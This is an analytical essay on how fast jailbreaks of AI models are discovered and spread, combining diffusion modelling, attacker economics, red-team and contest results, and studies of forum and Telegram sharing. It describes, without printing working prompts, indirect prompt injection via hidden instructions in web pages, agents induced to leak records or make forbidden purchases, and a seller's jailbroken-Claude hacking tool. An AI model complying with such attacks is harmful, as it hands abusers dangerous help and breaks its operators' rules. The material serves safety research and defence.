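Marketing researchers use a simple model of how new products spread, and it also helps in thinking about jailbreaks. The model assumes that some people adopt a product on their own and others copy people who already have it. Frank Bass introduced it in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested it on the sales of eleven products, where it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well.

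Let A be the number of people who have used an attack so far, and M the number who would eventually use it if nobody repaired the weakness. Then

dA/dt = (p + qA/M)(M − A)

The last bracket is the number of people who don't have the attack yet. Each day, each of them has a chance p of finding it independently, plus a chance qA/M of copying it from someone else, which grows as more people use the attack.

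To solve the equation, let F = A/M be the share of eventual users who already have the attack. Separating the variables and integrating from A(0) = 0 gives

ln[ (p + qF) / (p(1 − F)) ] = (p + q)t

and solving for A gives

A(t) = M × [1 − e^(−(p+q)t)] / [1 + (q/p) × e^(−(p+q)t)]

Suppose M is 10,000, p is 0.001 per day and q is 0.5 per day. These values are illustrative, not estimates for any real jailbreak. With them, about ten people a day find the attack independently at first, and each early user passes it on to about one new person every two days. The table shows the effect of a repair that stops the attack completely. The last column assumes that everyone who has the attack uses it once a day.

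| Day of repair | People who have used the attack | People the repair keeps from using it | Total uses before the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 69 | 9,931 | 79 |
| 7 | 606 | 9,394 | 1,111 |
| 10 | 2,291 | 7,709 | 5,004 |
| 14 | 6,892 | 3,108 | 23,094 |

Waiting from day 3 to day 7 adds 537 users, and waiting until day 10 adds another 1,685. The attack spreads fastest around day 12, when about 1,255 new people a day start using it. After that, the spread slows because fewer people are left to reach.

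Copying accounts for nearly all of this growth. Without copying (q = 0), only about 100 people would have the attack by day 10 instead of 2,291. Halving p would reduce the day-10 figure to 1,289, but halving q would reduce it to 431. *The Bass Model*, a teaching text, notes that a lower p delays the start of rapid growth, but in this example, making the attack ten times harder to find independently would delay the peak by less than five days.

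A developer can also learn little from the first week's user counts about how far an attack will spread. Suppose M were 100,000 instead of 10,000 and p were 0.0001 instead of 0.001. The attack would have 70 users by day 3 and 639 by day 7, almost the same as in the table, but it would eventually reach ten times as many people.

For ordinary products, *Product Adoption and Diffusion* gives average values of 0.0007 to 0.03 for p and 0.38 to 0.53 for q. The illustrative values are in those ranges, but marketing researchers usually measure p and q per year. The example uses them per day, so it assumes that a jailbreak spreads hundreds of times faster than a typical household product. That is plausible for free text, but the marketing data can't confirm it.

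### Where real attacks depart from the model

The model holds q constant, which does not fit the zero-day data. If q were 0.5 per day, an attack could not have stayed on a dozen or so computers for months. A more realistic q is close to zero while the finder keeps the attack secret and much higher once it becomes public. The curve in the example then begins on the day of the first public post, which could be months after the first abuse.

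A public post also spreads an attack differently from person-to-person copying. If a popular account publishes a jailbreak, thousands of people may see it that day, even if few had used it before. In the model, this is closer to a sudden jump in p, which in marketing also covers outside influences such as advertising. The number of users would then rise steeply, without the slow first week shown in the table.

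Another simplification is that M stays fixed. In the corporate attack data, companies protected themselves while the attacks were spreading, so the pool of possible victims shrank. For a jailbreak, M could fall as people lose interest or as the developer bans their accounts. It could also rise if news coverage attracts people who would not otherwise have looked for a jailbreak.

In the model, the day of repair also does not depend on how far the attack has spread, although heavy use makes an attack easier to notice. Suppose that each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of alerting the developer. With the numbers in the table, the developer would have an 8 percent chance of knowing by day 3, 67 percent by day 7 and more than 99 percent by day 10. If only 14 people had the attack and each used it once a day, the first alert would take 71 days on average. An attack that spreads quickly is therefore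 likely to be fixed sooner, while one that few people use can work for a long time before the developer notices it.

Public records contain too little data to estimate p and q for most software attacks. The early part of the curve is usually missing because most of the dates Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected are only the dates of catalogue listings.

### Why many attackers keep using old exploits

In the Bass model, people who come across an attack tend to adopt it. But an attacker who already has a working exploit may have little reason to switch to a new one. Allodi and Massacci (2015), in *The Work-Averse Attacker Model*, built a theory around this idea. It covers attackers who want to break into as many computers as possible, not those who pursue one particular victim. In simplified form, such an attacker switches to a new exploit only if

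n′ × r′ − c′ > n × r

Here n is the number of computers on which the old exploit still works, and r is the income from each. For the new exploit, these quantities are n′ and r′, and c′ is the cost of building or buying it and putting it to use.

Suppose an old exploit works on 30,000 computers and earns 10 cents from each, or $3,000. A new one would work on 50,000 computers and earn $5,000, but it would cost $4,000. The attacker would keep only $1,000, so the old exploit is more profitable until updates reduce its reach below 10,000 computers. If the new exploit were free, the attacker would earn more by switching immediately.

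To test the theory, Allodi and Massacci used Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers between July 2009 and July 2012. They looked at pairs of attacks on the same computer and checked whether the later one exploited the same flaw. Attacks on the same flaw remained more common than attacks on a new one until about 800 days had passed. After 1,000 days, about 20 percent still used the same flaw.

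Attackers replaced their exploits sooner for some kinds of software than for others. The median wait for an attack on a different flaw was 117 days for server software, 214 days for Internet Explorer and 454 days for browser plug-ins. Allodi and Massacci had predicted this order because they expected server software to get updates most regularly and plug-ins least, but they had no direct data on how often people updated each kind.

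In *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021) developed the theory further and tested it on about 2.3 million records of such pairs. The effects were in the directions the theory predicted, but it explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked. The researchers acknowledge that old exploits might instead last because few people have the skill to write new ones, even if attackers are eager to switch. The records don't identify the attackers, so they can't show which explanation is right.

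### What packaging an exploit does

Most attackers who target large numbers of computers don't write their own exploits. According to Allodi and colleagues, they take them from a shared pool, and some developers rent out exploits as a service. A customer then needs money instead of programming skill. This should raise q, because each person can adopt the attack more quickly, and M, because more people can use it.

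The increase in q would matter more in the early days. In the example, doubling M would raise the number of users on day 7 from 606 to about 1,213, while doubling q to 1 per day would raise it to about 5,243. These figures are calculated from the model, and none of the attack studies here measured q before and after somebody packaged an exploit. The worms in the Symantec data show how far automation can spread an attack, but they increase the number of victims and not necessarily the number of attackers.

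Packaging can also concentrate attacks on a few flaws. Criminal attack tools typically contain only a handful of exploits, so attacks on a flaw that the toolmakers leave out may hardly spread. A collection of jailbreaks could similarly make a few prompts very popular while other weaknesses stay almost unused.

### When copying takes no skill

A jailbreak that works by pasting in text is a kind of packaged exploit. The person who found it may have spent days on it, but the next user only needs to copy it, so c′ in the switching rule is close to zero. Allodi and colleagues note that an attacker with no such costs would behave much like the all-powerful attacker of traditional security theory, who exploits every available weakness.

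The closest real example in their data involves Internet Explorer 7. Attackers generally used only one exploit in large numbers for each version of a program, but they used two for this one. The published code for the two was almost identical, apart from some rearrangement and different variable names. Using the second took little extra work, so attackers had good reason to use both. This is only one case, but it suggests that users would collect many jailbreaks if each took only a moment to copy.

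A user who pastes a prompt also gets the answer directly, without having to find a target or a way to profit. Many people who would never break into a computer might try a jailbreak out of curiosity, so M could be large even if few of them mean any harm.

Old jailbreaks are less likely than old software exploits to stay useful for years, because a repair to a hosted model reaches everyone at once. After the repair, even a user who dislikes extra work must find another prompt or give up. Open-weight models are the exception, since people can keep running old copies.

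Some jailbreaks, however, are hard to copy and may take many attempts, custom software or enough expertise to adapt the method to each new question. Such a method would spread more like a software exploit that demands skill, with a low q and a small M. It might never reach a public forum, and a few capable users could keep it for months, as the attackers did with most of the 18 flaws in Symantec's records.

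## How soon after release does someone get past a model's safeguards?

Someone usually gets a forbidden answer out of a new model within days of its release, and often on the first day. A universal jailbreak, which works across a wide range of forbidden requests, takes more work. Expert testers have needed six or seven hours to build one for some well-protected models, but only minutes for others. It is least clear how soon a new model gives an attacker real help, because a forbidden answer may be wrong or easy to find elsewhere.

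Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks shows why these outcomes need separate treatment. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily a person can turn it into a working attack, and how easy it is to obtain. A jailbreak that adds nothing gets the lowest rating, however many tasks it works on. Anthropic's example is a model jailbroken into finding Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. That would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could find the flaw, but every scanner now detects it, so the same result would get the lowest rating today.

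### Claims from the first days

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after about 5,000 hours of testing by people trying to break it. At least three security firms said they had jailbroken it within a day, according to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method*. NeuralTrust got instructions for making a Molotov cocktail after three messages, and Tenable got similar instructions after four. SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave the model a safety score of 13.6 percent without a system prompt and 57.1 percent with a basic one.

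These claims are better evidence of speed than of danger. Petrol bomb recipes have long been easy to find, and one answer on one subject doesn't show that the same method would work on others. SPLX's test was much broader, but its lower score is for a model running without the instructions that a finished product would normally include. Security firms also gain publicity from publishing such results early.

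Someone got past Fable 5's safeguards just as quickly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, dated 9 June, concluded that breaking its cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that by 12 June, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator had published a jailbreak that went viral, and Anthropic had disabled the model, citing a US government directive. Hall was writing for 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for weaknesses in AI systems.

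A quick public jailbreak can be consistent with a system card that reports strong safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies (2025) explains that developers concentrate their strongest protections on a few subjects. On one model, his team needed about five hours to build a universal jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other harmful subjects. Someone who wants to post any forbidden answer can choose a subject with weaker protections than the one the system card may describe.

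The number of people trying matters too. If each attempt works with probability s, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts works is

1 − (1 − s)^n

If one attempt in 100,000 gets past a model's safeguards and users make 500,000 attempts on the first day, the chance of at least one success that day is 99.3 percent, although a person who makes 20 attempts has only a 0.02 percent chance. To cut the first-day chance to 50 percent, the developer would have to reduce the success rate to about one in 720,000. Many people try the same few methods, so real attempts aren't independent and the true chance would be lower. Still, the date of the first bypass is a poor measure of whether a new version is better protected, because a popular model could be much safer than its predecessor and be bypassed just as quickly.

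### Known attacks on release day

0DIN keeps a catalogue of previously published or collected attacks and runs all of them against each new model as soon as it is released. Hall reports that 130 of the attacks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on its successor Opus 4.8, and 11 on Fable 5.

The drop is encouraging, but Hall doesn't give the catalogue's size, so we can't turn the counts into success rates. Eleven working attacks would be 5.5 percent of a catalogue of 200 and 0.55 percent of a catalogue of 2,000. The catalogue may also have grown between tests. If it did, the share of attacks that worked fell even faster than the count. Hall also doesn't define a working jailbreak, which could mean anything from a single forbidden answer to a universal method.

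The figure for Fable 5 is the least certain of the three. Hall calls it a minimum because Anthropic suspended access while 0DIN was still testing, but doesn't say how much of the catalogue 0DIN had tried by then. 0DIN also sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks, so it has a commercial interest in showing that they still work. That is a reason to doubt the emphasis on the remaining 11, but it doesn't explain why 0DIN would report such a large improvement.

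Another test from the same week also found that fixed attacks had become much less effective. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used an automated tool to attack the two models hundreds of thousands of times, covering 7,826 harmful goals. Three other models judged each apparent success by majority vote. Both Claude models resisted most attacks. Fixed ways of disguising a request had almost stopped working, and most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapt to the model's answers. The study appeared on 15 June, three days after Anthropic disabled Fable 5, so the researchers presumably attacked that model within days of its release.

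Anthropic launched Fable 5 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, so some of its improvement may come from those rather than the model itself. If so, many old attacks could start working again wherever the classifiers stop running. Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers have stopped running before, on its contractor platforms.

An abuser needs only one working attack, so even 11 are enough. Someone with a ready-made collection of attacks can find the first one that works within a few hours of a model's release.

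### Why old attacks can miss a regression

*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* shows that old attacks can also give a false sense of progress. The study used a program that generates attacks, keeps the most successful ones and varies them again. The program ran three times against each of four generations of Google's Gemma, with about 10,000 attempts per run. The study then tried the surviving attacks from each generation on the other three. An attack counted as successful only if a judge model classified the answer as harmful and not a refusal.

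| Share of attempts that produced a harmful answer | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks evolved against this generation | 21.3% | 19.0% | 33.7% | 12.3% |
| Attacks evolved against other generations | 4.7–7.9% | At most 7.9% | 4.5–6.7% | 1.4–2.8% |
| Plain harmful requests, with no attack | 5.2% | 5.2% | 11.3% | 4.6% |

Attacks evolved against Gemma 2 succeeded 19.0 percent of the time, and a fresh search against Gemma 3 raised the success rate to 33.7 percent. A tester who only reused the Gemma 2 attacks on Gemma 3 might have concluded that the new model was safer, because their success rate fell to between 4.5 and 6.7 percent. The search tailors its attacks to one model's peculiarities, so they do worse on almost any other model, even a weaker one.

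Plain requests, the cheapest of the three tests, revealed the regression, but reused attacks did not. Of the same 400 requests sent to each generation, about 45 produced harmful answers from Gemma 3, compared with about 21 from Gemma 2. Much of the change was in misinformation, where the success rate of evolved attacks rose from 16.7 to 79.6 percent. The rate for cybercrime also rose, from 47.2 to 83.3 percent, although the Gemma 2 runs varied widely on that subject.

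Every Gemma 3 run had a higher success rate than every Gemma 2 or Gemma 4 run, but the study doesn't claim statistical significance because it had only three runs per model. The judge's labels are also uncertain. When a larger model rechecked 46 answers the judge had labeled harmful, it gave only 34 of them the same label. The two models' labels matched much more often on whether an answer was a refusal.

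0DIN's finding that 91 old attacks worked on Opus 4.8 is compatible with the low transfer rates between Gemma generations. 0DIN counts the attacks that still work, while the Gemma study gives the share that do. Each Gemma collection could hold 288 attacks, so transfer rates of 1.4 to 7.9 percent could leave about 4 to 23 working attacks in a full collection. The count matters more to an abuser, but a developer judging whether a model has become safer needs the share and must also consider how the attacks were chosen.

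The attacks also differ. People submit techniques to a catalogue because those techniques have worked before, and they value one that works on several models more than one that works on only a single version. The Gemma search rewarded success against only one model at a time, so it did not favor techniques that work on several.

The definition of success can change the result even more. An earlier version of the Gemma study counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a success, which made transfer between generations look 6 to 16 times higher. Most of those extra answers were not harmful. Similarly, a claim that an old attack "still works" could mean only that the model didn't refuse.

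A regression that revives a known attack is quick to find. Replaying a collection of attacks on Gemma took about eight minutes, while evolving a new collection took about four hours. But if an update opens a new weakness, replaying old attacks may reveal little, and someone has to search again or try plain requests in many areas.

At the Gemma rates, an ordinary user who tried 50 plain requests on each model would get about three harmful answers from Gemma 2 and six from Gemma 3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But an abuser needs only one useful answer, so people could be exploiting a regression without any of them noticing that protection has weakened.

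### How long experts need

Expert testing gives firmer figures than public claims because the testers record their effort and aim for a demanding result. AISI, a government body that has been testing leading models since November 2023, looks for universal jailbreaks that reliably produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI said it had found one in every system it had tested.

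The table combines times from AISI and Davies with newer results that OpenAI published in its system cards.

| Model | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two models released six months apart in 2024–25 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two models | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers, as of December 2025 | Biological misuse | About 30 minutes to 5 hours |
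| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |

The time testers needed to get past the safeguards rose roughly fortyfold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, partly because they broke the earlier model with an attack that was already public but needed a new one for the later model. The increase is still progress, because blocking public attacks removes the easiest way in for people who can't invent their own. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a new attack.

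AISI doesn't name the two models, so the comparison doesn't show that any one developer's product improved fortyfold. Protection also varied greatly between developers at the same time. Davies attributes the gains mainly to targeted investment in safeguards such as separate classifiers, and calls attack time a rough measure.

The results from 2026 don't show another large increase. AISI's jailbreak got GPT-5.5 to give forbidden answers to every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had provided, including in multi-step tasks. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but AISI couldn't check whether the final ones worked because the version OpenAI supplied was misconfigured.

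AISI also found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6. OpenAI gave AISI information that ordinary attackers don't have, including the exact wording of the safety policy, the monitoring model's reasoning and immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. This probably made the jailbreaks much faster to find. Because these results concern cybersecurity and the earlier ones concern biology, comparing them doesn't show whether safeguards in either field are getting better or worse.

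OpenAI also paid for a much larger effort before releasing GPT-5.6. Four private organisations tested the safeguards for more than a month, and automated searches used over 700,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI says it fixed everything the private testers found before launch and worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks that AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks.

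These figures measure hours of expert work, not days after release. AISI often starts testing before launch, so it already knows how to exploit some weaknesses by release day, although the developer has a chance to block those methods first. After launch, one expert could match a six-hour effort in a day. But few people have that expertise, and those who do might not choose the same model or subject.

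### Attempts and transfer in a large contest

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI security, ran a public contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with AISI among the sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to get agents built on 22 models to break their rules. Prizes totalling $171,800 rewarded people for succeeding early as well as for succeeding often.

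More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 29, and participants got every model to commit every type of forbidden behaviour. Participants averaged about 900 attempts and 31 successes each, although the actual distribution was probably very uneven. The contest covered 44 simulated workplaces, with offences such as leaking private records or making a prohibited purchase. A success therefore shows that an agent broke a rule, but doesn't show that it gave dangerous technical help.

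The contest also included two types of attack. In a direct attack, the user tries to make the agent misbehave, and 5.7 percent of sessions succeeded. In an indirect attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and 27.1 percent succeeded. The direct rate is the relevant one for adversarial users who talk to a model themselves. The higher rate for indirect attacks suggests that a new browsing or document feature may be easier to attack than the chat box, even if the model's refusals haven't changed.

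Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and tried them on 19 models, including two that weren't in the contest. With one attempt per behaviour, the attacks produced violations on 20 to 60 percent of behaviours, depending on the model. Ten attempts produced violations on nearly all behaviours for most models, and 100 attempts did so for almost all models.

The figure of 10 to 100 attempts applies to someone who starts with a very good collection of attacks, as 0DIN did on release day. The attacks tested here had already succeeded in the contest and then passed a stricter filter, and producing them took 1.8 million attempts. The figure therefore doesn't show that anyone can break a new agent within 100 tries, because it leaves out the attempts needed to discover an attack.

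The contest attacks transferred well between models, especially those from the same developer. Attacks that beat the more robust models also tended to work on the weaker ones. One reusable attack produced violations on 45 to 58 percent of behaviours in three Gemini models, and on 33 percent in two models from other developers. An update that keeps most of its predecessor's training could therefore keep many of its weaknesses.

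Even a low rate of transfer adds up quickly over many attempts. If each attack in a collection had an independent 5 percent chance of working on a new model, ten attacks would give a 40 percent chance of at least one success, and 100 would give more than 99 percent. Low transfer per attack in the Gemma study can therefore be consistent with Gray Swan's finding that almost every agent failed within 100 attempts. The two tests also used different models, attacks and definitions of success.

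Stronger defences reduce the number of people who can find a way through, as a smaller contest in September 2025 showed. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analysed ten days of attacks by 217 active players on 11 challenges built for the event. About 98 percent of players solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34 percent, or just over 70 people, solved the last and hardest one, which had several layers of defence. Layered defences lower p in the Bass model, the chance that any one person finds an attack independently, but with thousands of people trying, someone may still find one quickly.

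More capable models are not reliably harder to break. AISI compared the robustness of models in the Gray Swan contest with their scores on a difficult science test, and those scores explained only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be at least as well protected as the one it replaces.

### From a jailbreak to real help

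A model that answers forbidden questions may still be of little use to an attacker. AISI notes that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. This caveat matters most for the quickest jailbreaks, because people often demonstrate them with answers that are easy to obtain and well known.

OpenAI, like Anthropic in its 2025 plan, expects serious misuse to take many answers, and it estimates dozens to hundreds of exchanges for cyberattacks. If a jailbreak gets through at each step with probability r, it gets through k steps in a row with probability r^k. A jailbreak that works nine times in ten would complete 50 steps without a block only 0.5 percent of the time, while one that works 99 times in 100 would do so 61 percent of the time. An attacker can retry a blocked step, but each retry takes time and gives the developer another chance to detect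 the attack through monitoring.

OpenAI measured this difference on GPT-5.6 Sol with CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With the blocking safeguards off, the model completed 83.6 percent of the tasks without a jailbreak and 83.0 percent with the best universal jailbreak from the automated search. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model completed only 10.0 percent, and after further repairs it completed none.

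AISI's human testers did better than the automated search. Some of their GPT-5.6 jailbreaks allowed long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, and appeared to preserve the model's abilities on public tests of offensive hacking. This is the strongest evidence that a few hours of expert work can unlock capabilities an attacker would value. But these testers had inside information, worked on test tasks and reported what they found. An outside attacker would have to find the jailbreak without the feedback these testers had, keep the account open and succeed against a real target, and none of these tests measured how long that takes.

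## How do jailbreaks travel through online communities?

Studies of forum posts show where jailbreaks first appear in public, how quickly they reach other platforms and how many people spread them.

### The first year of sharing

The first systematic study, *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), covers December 2022 to December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. The researchers collected 15,140 prompts from 14 sources: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two published datasets. They counted 1,405 as jailbreaks, mostly because users had tagged them that way or posted them somewhere meant for jailbreaks. The totals of this collection, known as JailbreakHub, are approximate. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) considered its labels inaccurate and relabelled the jailbreaks by hand before reusing them.

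Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts (3.5 percent) kept refining and sharing them for more than 100 days. They averaged nine jailbreaks each and contributed up to 18 percent of the total. The most active one shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days, and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4. Someone like this is well placed to notice when an update weakens a model.

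Shen and colleagues also report 131 "jailbreak communities", but these are groups of similarly worded prompts, not groups of people. About nine in ten had fewer than nine prompts. On average, the small groups came from two accounts, appeared on two sources and lasted 42 days. The larger groups averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapt the prompts that work, while the rest soon disappear. That is plausible, but a group with more prompts has more chances to appear in many places, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

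Jailbreaks generally appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later. One group of prompts spread much more slowly, taking 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. This was because people had asked others, in comments on Discord, not to post the prompts publicly so that they would escape detection.

Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62 percent of each month's jailbreaks. From September, the websites supplied more than 75 percent. Shen and colleagues interpret this as a change in users' habits, and one website, FlowGPT, became a major source. However, three of the six Discord servers supplied no prompts after September, so some of the shift may only reflect those servers becoming inactive while their members posted elsewhere.

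A jailbreak can stay online long after the developer has blocked it. Five jailbreaks had success rates of at least 95 percent on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. It may not have worked all that time, because the tests used fixed versions of the models from March 2023. When Shen and colleagues tried their test prompts on the ChatGPT version released that November, about 71 percent succeeded less than a tenth of the time.

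JailbreakHub leaves out private messages, criminal forums and any Discord server that the researchers didn't find through a public directory. It also records who posted a jailbreak but not who used one. Reddit's r/ChatGPTJailbreak had about 13,500 members at the time, but only 183 accounts had shared a jailbreak there, about one for every 74 members. Nobody knows how many of the other members used the jailbreaks they read there.

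### A snapshot from 2025

In *PrompTrend*, Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues (2025) built a system to follow jailbreaks across platforms and retest them 7, 30, 90 and 180 days after discovery. So far they have published only a snapshot from January to May 2025, without the retests. Their example of a jailbreak moving between platforms is hypothetical, so the study doesn't measure how quickly jailbreaks spread.

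It shows where people were posting. The system found 352 candidates, and 198 distinct prompts remained after the researchers removed unreadable files and near-duplicates.

| Source | JailbreakHub, December 2022 to December 2023 | PrompTrend, January to May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 469 (33%) | 85 (43%) |
| Reddit | 425 (30%) | 62 (31%) |
| Prompt-sharing websites | 509 (36%) | Not covered |
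| GitHub (a site for sharing code) | Not covered | 36 (18%) |
| Security forums | Not covered | 15 (8%) |
| Published datasets | 2 (under 1%) | Not covered |

Counting only Discord and Reddit, Discord's share rose from 52 to 58 percent between the two studies. The full figures show a ten-point rise, but much of that is because PrompTrend left out the prompt-sharing websites. Even the smaller rise may not be real, because the studies picked different forums and removed duplicates differently.

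Gasmi and colleagues tested each prompt in 71 altered forms on nine commercial models. Only about 2 percent of the trials produced harmful content (2.8 percent for prompts from Discord and 2.1 percent for those from Reddit). Many of the alterations may have spoiled a prompt that worked as posted, so the low rate doesn't show how many of the shared jailbreaks worked in their original form. It does suggest that someone who picks a random jailbreak and changes it blindly will usually fail.

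None of the prompts reached the highest band of the study's risk score. Gasmi and colleagues think the people who find the most dangerous techniques keep them private. That could be true, but we would also expect this result if few such techniques existed, and we can't determine which explanation is right from a study of public, English-language forums.

### Inventing, adapting and copying

The best measurements of copying come from an online game. In Tensor Trust, each player protected a virtual bank account by writing instructions for a language model, and other players wrote messages meant to make the model grant them access. Players could read every attack on their own account, including failed ones. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses the game's records from June 2023 to February 2024. The table covers about 300,000 attacks on other players, excluding very short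 texts and stolen passwords.

| Origin of the attack text | Share of attacks | Share of successful attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker was the first to use it in the game | 74.5% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| The attacker had earlier received a similar text | 10.7% | 14.8% | 8.7% |
| The attacker had earlier received the same text | 8.9% | 23.2% | 16.4% |
| Others had used it before, but how the attacker got it is unknown | 5.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |

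Most attacks were new texts, and most of those failed. Texts that the attacker had received from someone else worked four times as often as new ones, largely because players were choosy about what they copied. Within a week, players reused 10 percent of the attacks that had beaten their own defences, but only 0.7 percent of those that had failed.

Copying was also quick. Of the successful attacks that players reused within two weeks, they reused 81 percent on the first day. But most chains were short. When a player received a text and later used it, the sender had also received it from someone else in only 18 percent of cases. The longest chain ran through seven players.

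Receiving an attack rarely led players to start attacking. Most reuse came from players who were already attacking others frequently, and only 6 of the 3,244 attackers began with a text they had received. But the game gave everyone a reason to attack from the start, so it can't show whether people who would never have looked for a jailbreak will try one that goes viral.

The table probably overstates how much players invented. A player who brought in a text from a Discord server would count as its first user, as would one who changed a few words of their own earlier attack. The game also ran on older models, and players succeeded by getting into a pretend bank account, not by getting dangerous help. The exact shares may therefore be quite different for jailbreaks, but the basic pattern should carry over, with many people trying things that don't work and others quickly copying the few that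 do.

Skilled users may now be copying fewer prompts. *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* (Stevens) describes activity that a security firm observed on forums, GitHub and Telegram from July 2025 to July 2026. Earlier users often pasted in a prompt to see what happened, whereas some now experiment with more complex methods. If skilled users are copying less, it will be harder to tell from posts how far a technique has spread, because each user's version will look different.

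### Where people share jailbreaks now

In December 2025, Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had grown to more than 229,000 users, about 17 times its size in 2023. According to PiunikaWeb, Reddit gave no warning and cited a rule against interfering with the site's normal use. X also planned to forbid jailbreaking in its terms of service from 15 January 2026. Many of the subreddit's users went to Discord and some moved their prompts to decentralised platforms, but PiunikaWeb gives no figures for either group.

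The threat intelligence firm Open Measures studied what each platform was used for in 2026. IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares* reports that people come across jailbreaks on the anonymous forum 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. They use X mostly for promotion, and it leads readers to the other sites. Ryan Aliapoulios, the researcher behind the study, called the description of X as a gateway more of a "subjective interpretation" than a finding from data. Jailbreaks also don't follow a fixed route between platforms, and one could start on Discord and never leave it.

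Post counts give some evidence that Telegram is important for selling. The October edition of Flashpoint's *AI Threat Report* counted 13.6 million Telegram posts advertising AI services in illicit communities, compared with 10,339 on Reddit. These posts advertise all kinds of AI services, not just jailbreaks, and a seller can post the same advertisement thousands of times. The gap shows where sellers advertise, but we can't use it to estimate the number of sellers or buyers.

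Jailbreaks also spread through criminal forums. *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) examined 163 discussions on 21 of these forums from January to July 2025, with 1,661 contributors. Most of the conversations about jailbreaking explained how to do it or offered ready-to-use prompts. Some users also brought in ideas from published research. On 9 July 2025, for example, a user of the forum XSS linked to an academic paper on a new jailbreak method that had come out the month before.

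Even so, Dupont and colleagues concluded that criminals' use of AI was still at the "experimental curiosity stage". Forum users discussed 27 AI products made for crime, but only six came up more than twice. Users dismissed several as scams or as ordinary chatbots with a jailbreak added, and worried that others were traps. This distrust probably slowed the spread, because buyers who expect to be cheated wait for others to try a product first.

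Those discussions predate Anthropic's Fable 5, but more recent ones show that some of these communities follow new releases closely. *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web*, by the security firm ZeroFox, describes talk of alleged jailbreaks for the model and cites a dark-web forum post about it from 10 June 2026, the day after its release. ZeroFox also found people offering jailbreaks for other Claude models on Telegram. Such claims and offers show interest in jailbreaks, but not that the jailbreaks work.

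### From a free tutorial to a product

On 13 March 2026, a seller called Trim, then new to a Russian-language crime forum, posted a free guide there to jailbreaking Claude Opus. Trim wrote that the aim was to earn trust, and another user soon replied to confirm the methods. On 21 June, Trim returned with a tool that used jailbroken models, including Claude, to scan websites for security weaknesses. Maor (2026) described the case on 21 July for the security firm Cato Networks in *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform*.

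By these dates, Trim took 100 days to get from the tutorial to an advertised product. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) dates the first post to 31 March, which would make it 82 days. Neither figure measures how long the jailbreak took to spread, because the guide was available to everyone on the forum from the first day.

Maor and Mascellino both describe the tool as commercial, but neither reports a paying customer. Trim offered free access to the first 50 testers and was looking for partners to help make money from it. The descriptions of what the tool could do come largely from Trim's own posts. The case shows that someone turned jailbreaks into a product that others could use without learning the technique, but it doesn't show how many people used it.

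Another month passed between the advertisement and Cato's report. Anthropic may have noticed sooner through its own monitoring, but neither source gives a date, so we can't calculate how long the abusers had before it noticed. Banning the accounts involved might not have stopped Trim for long, because Trim's guide included directions for buying resold access to Claude for $4.

### Why people share, and how that affects speed

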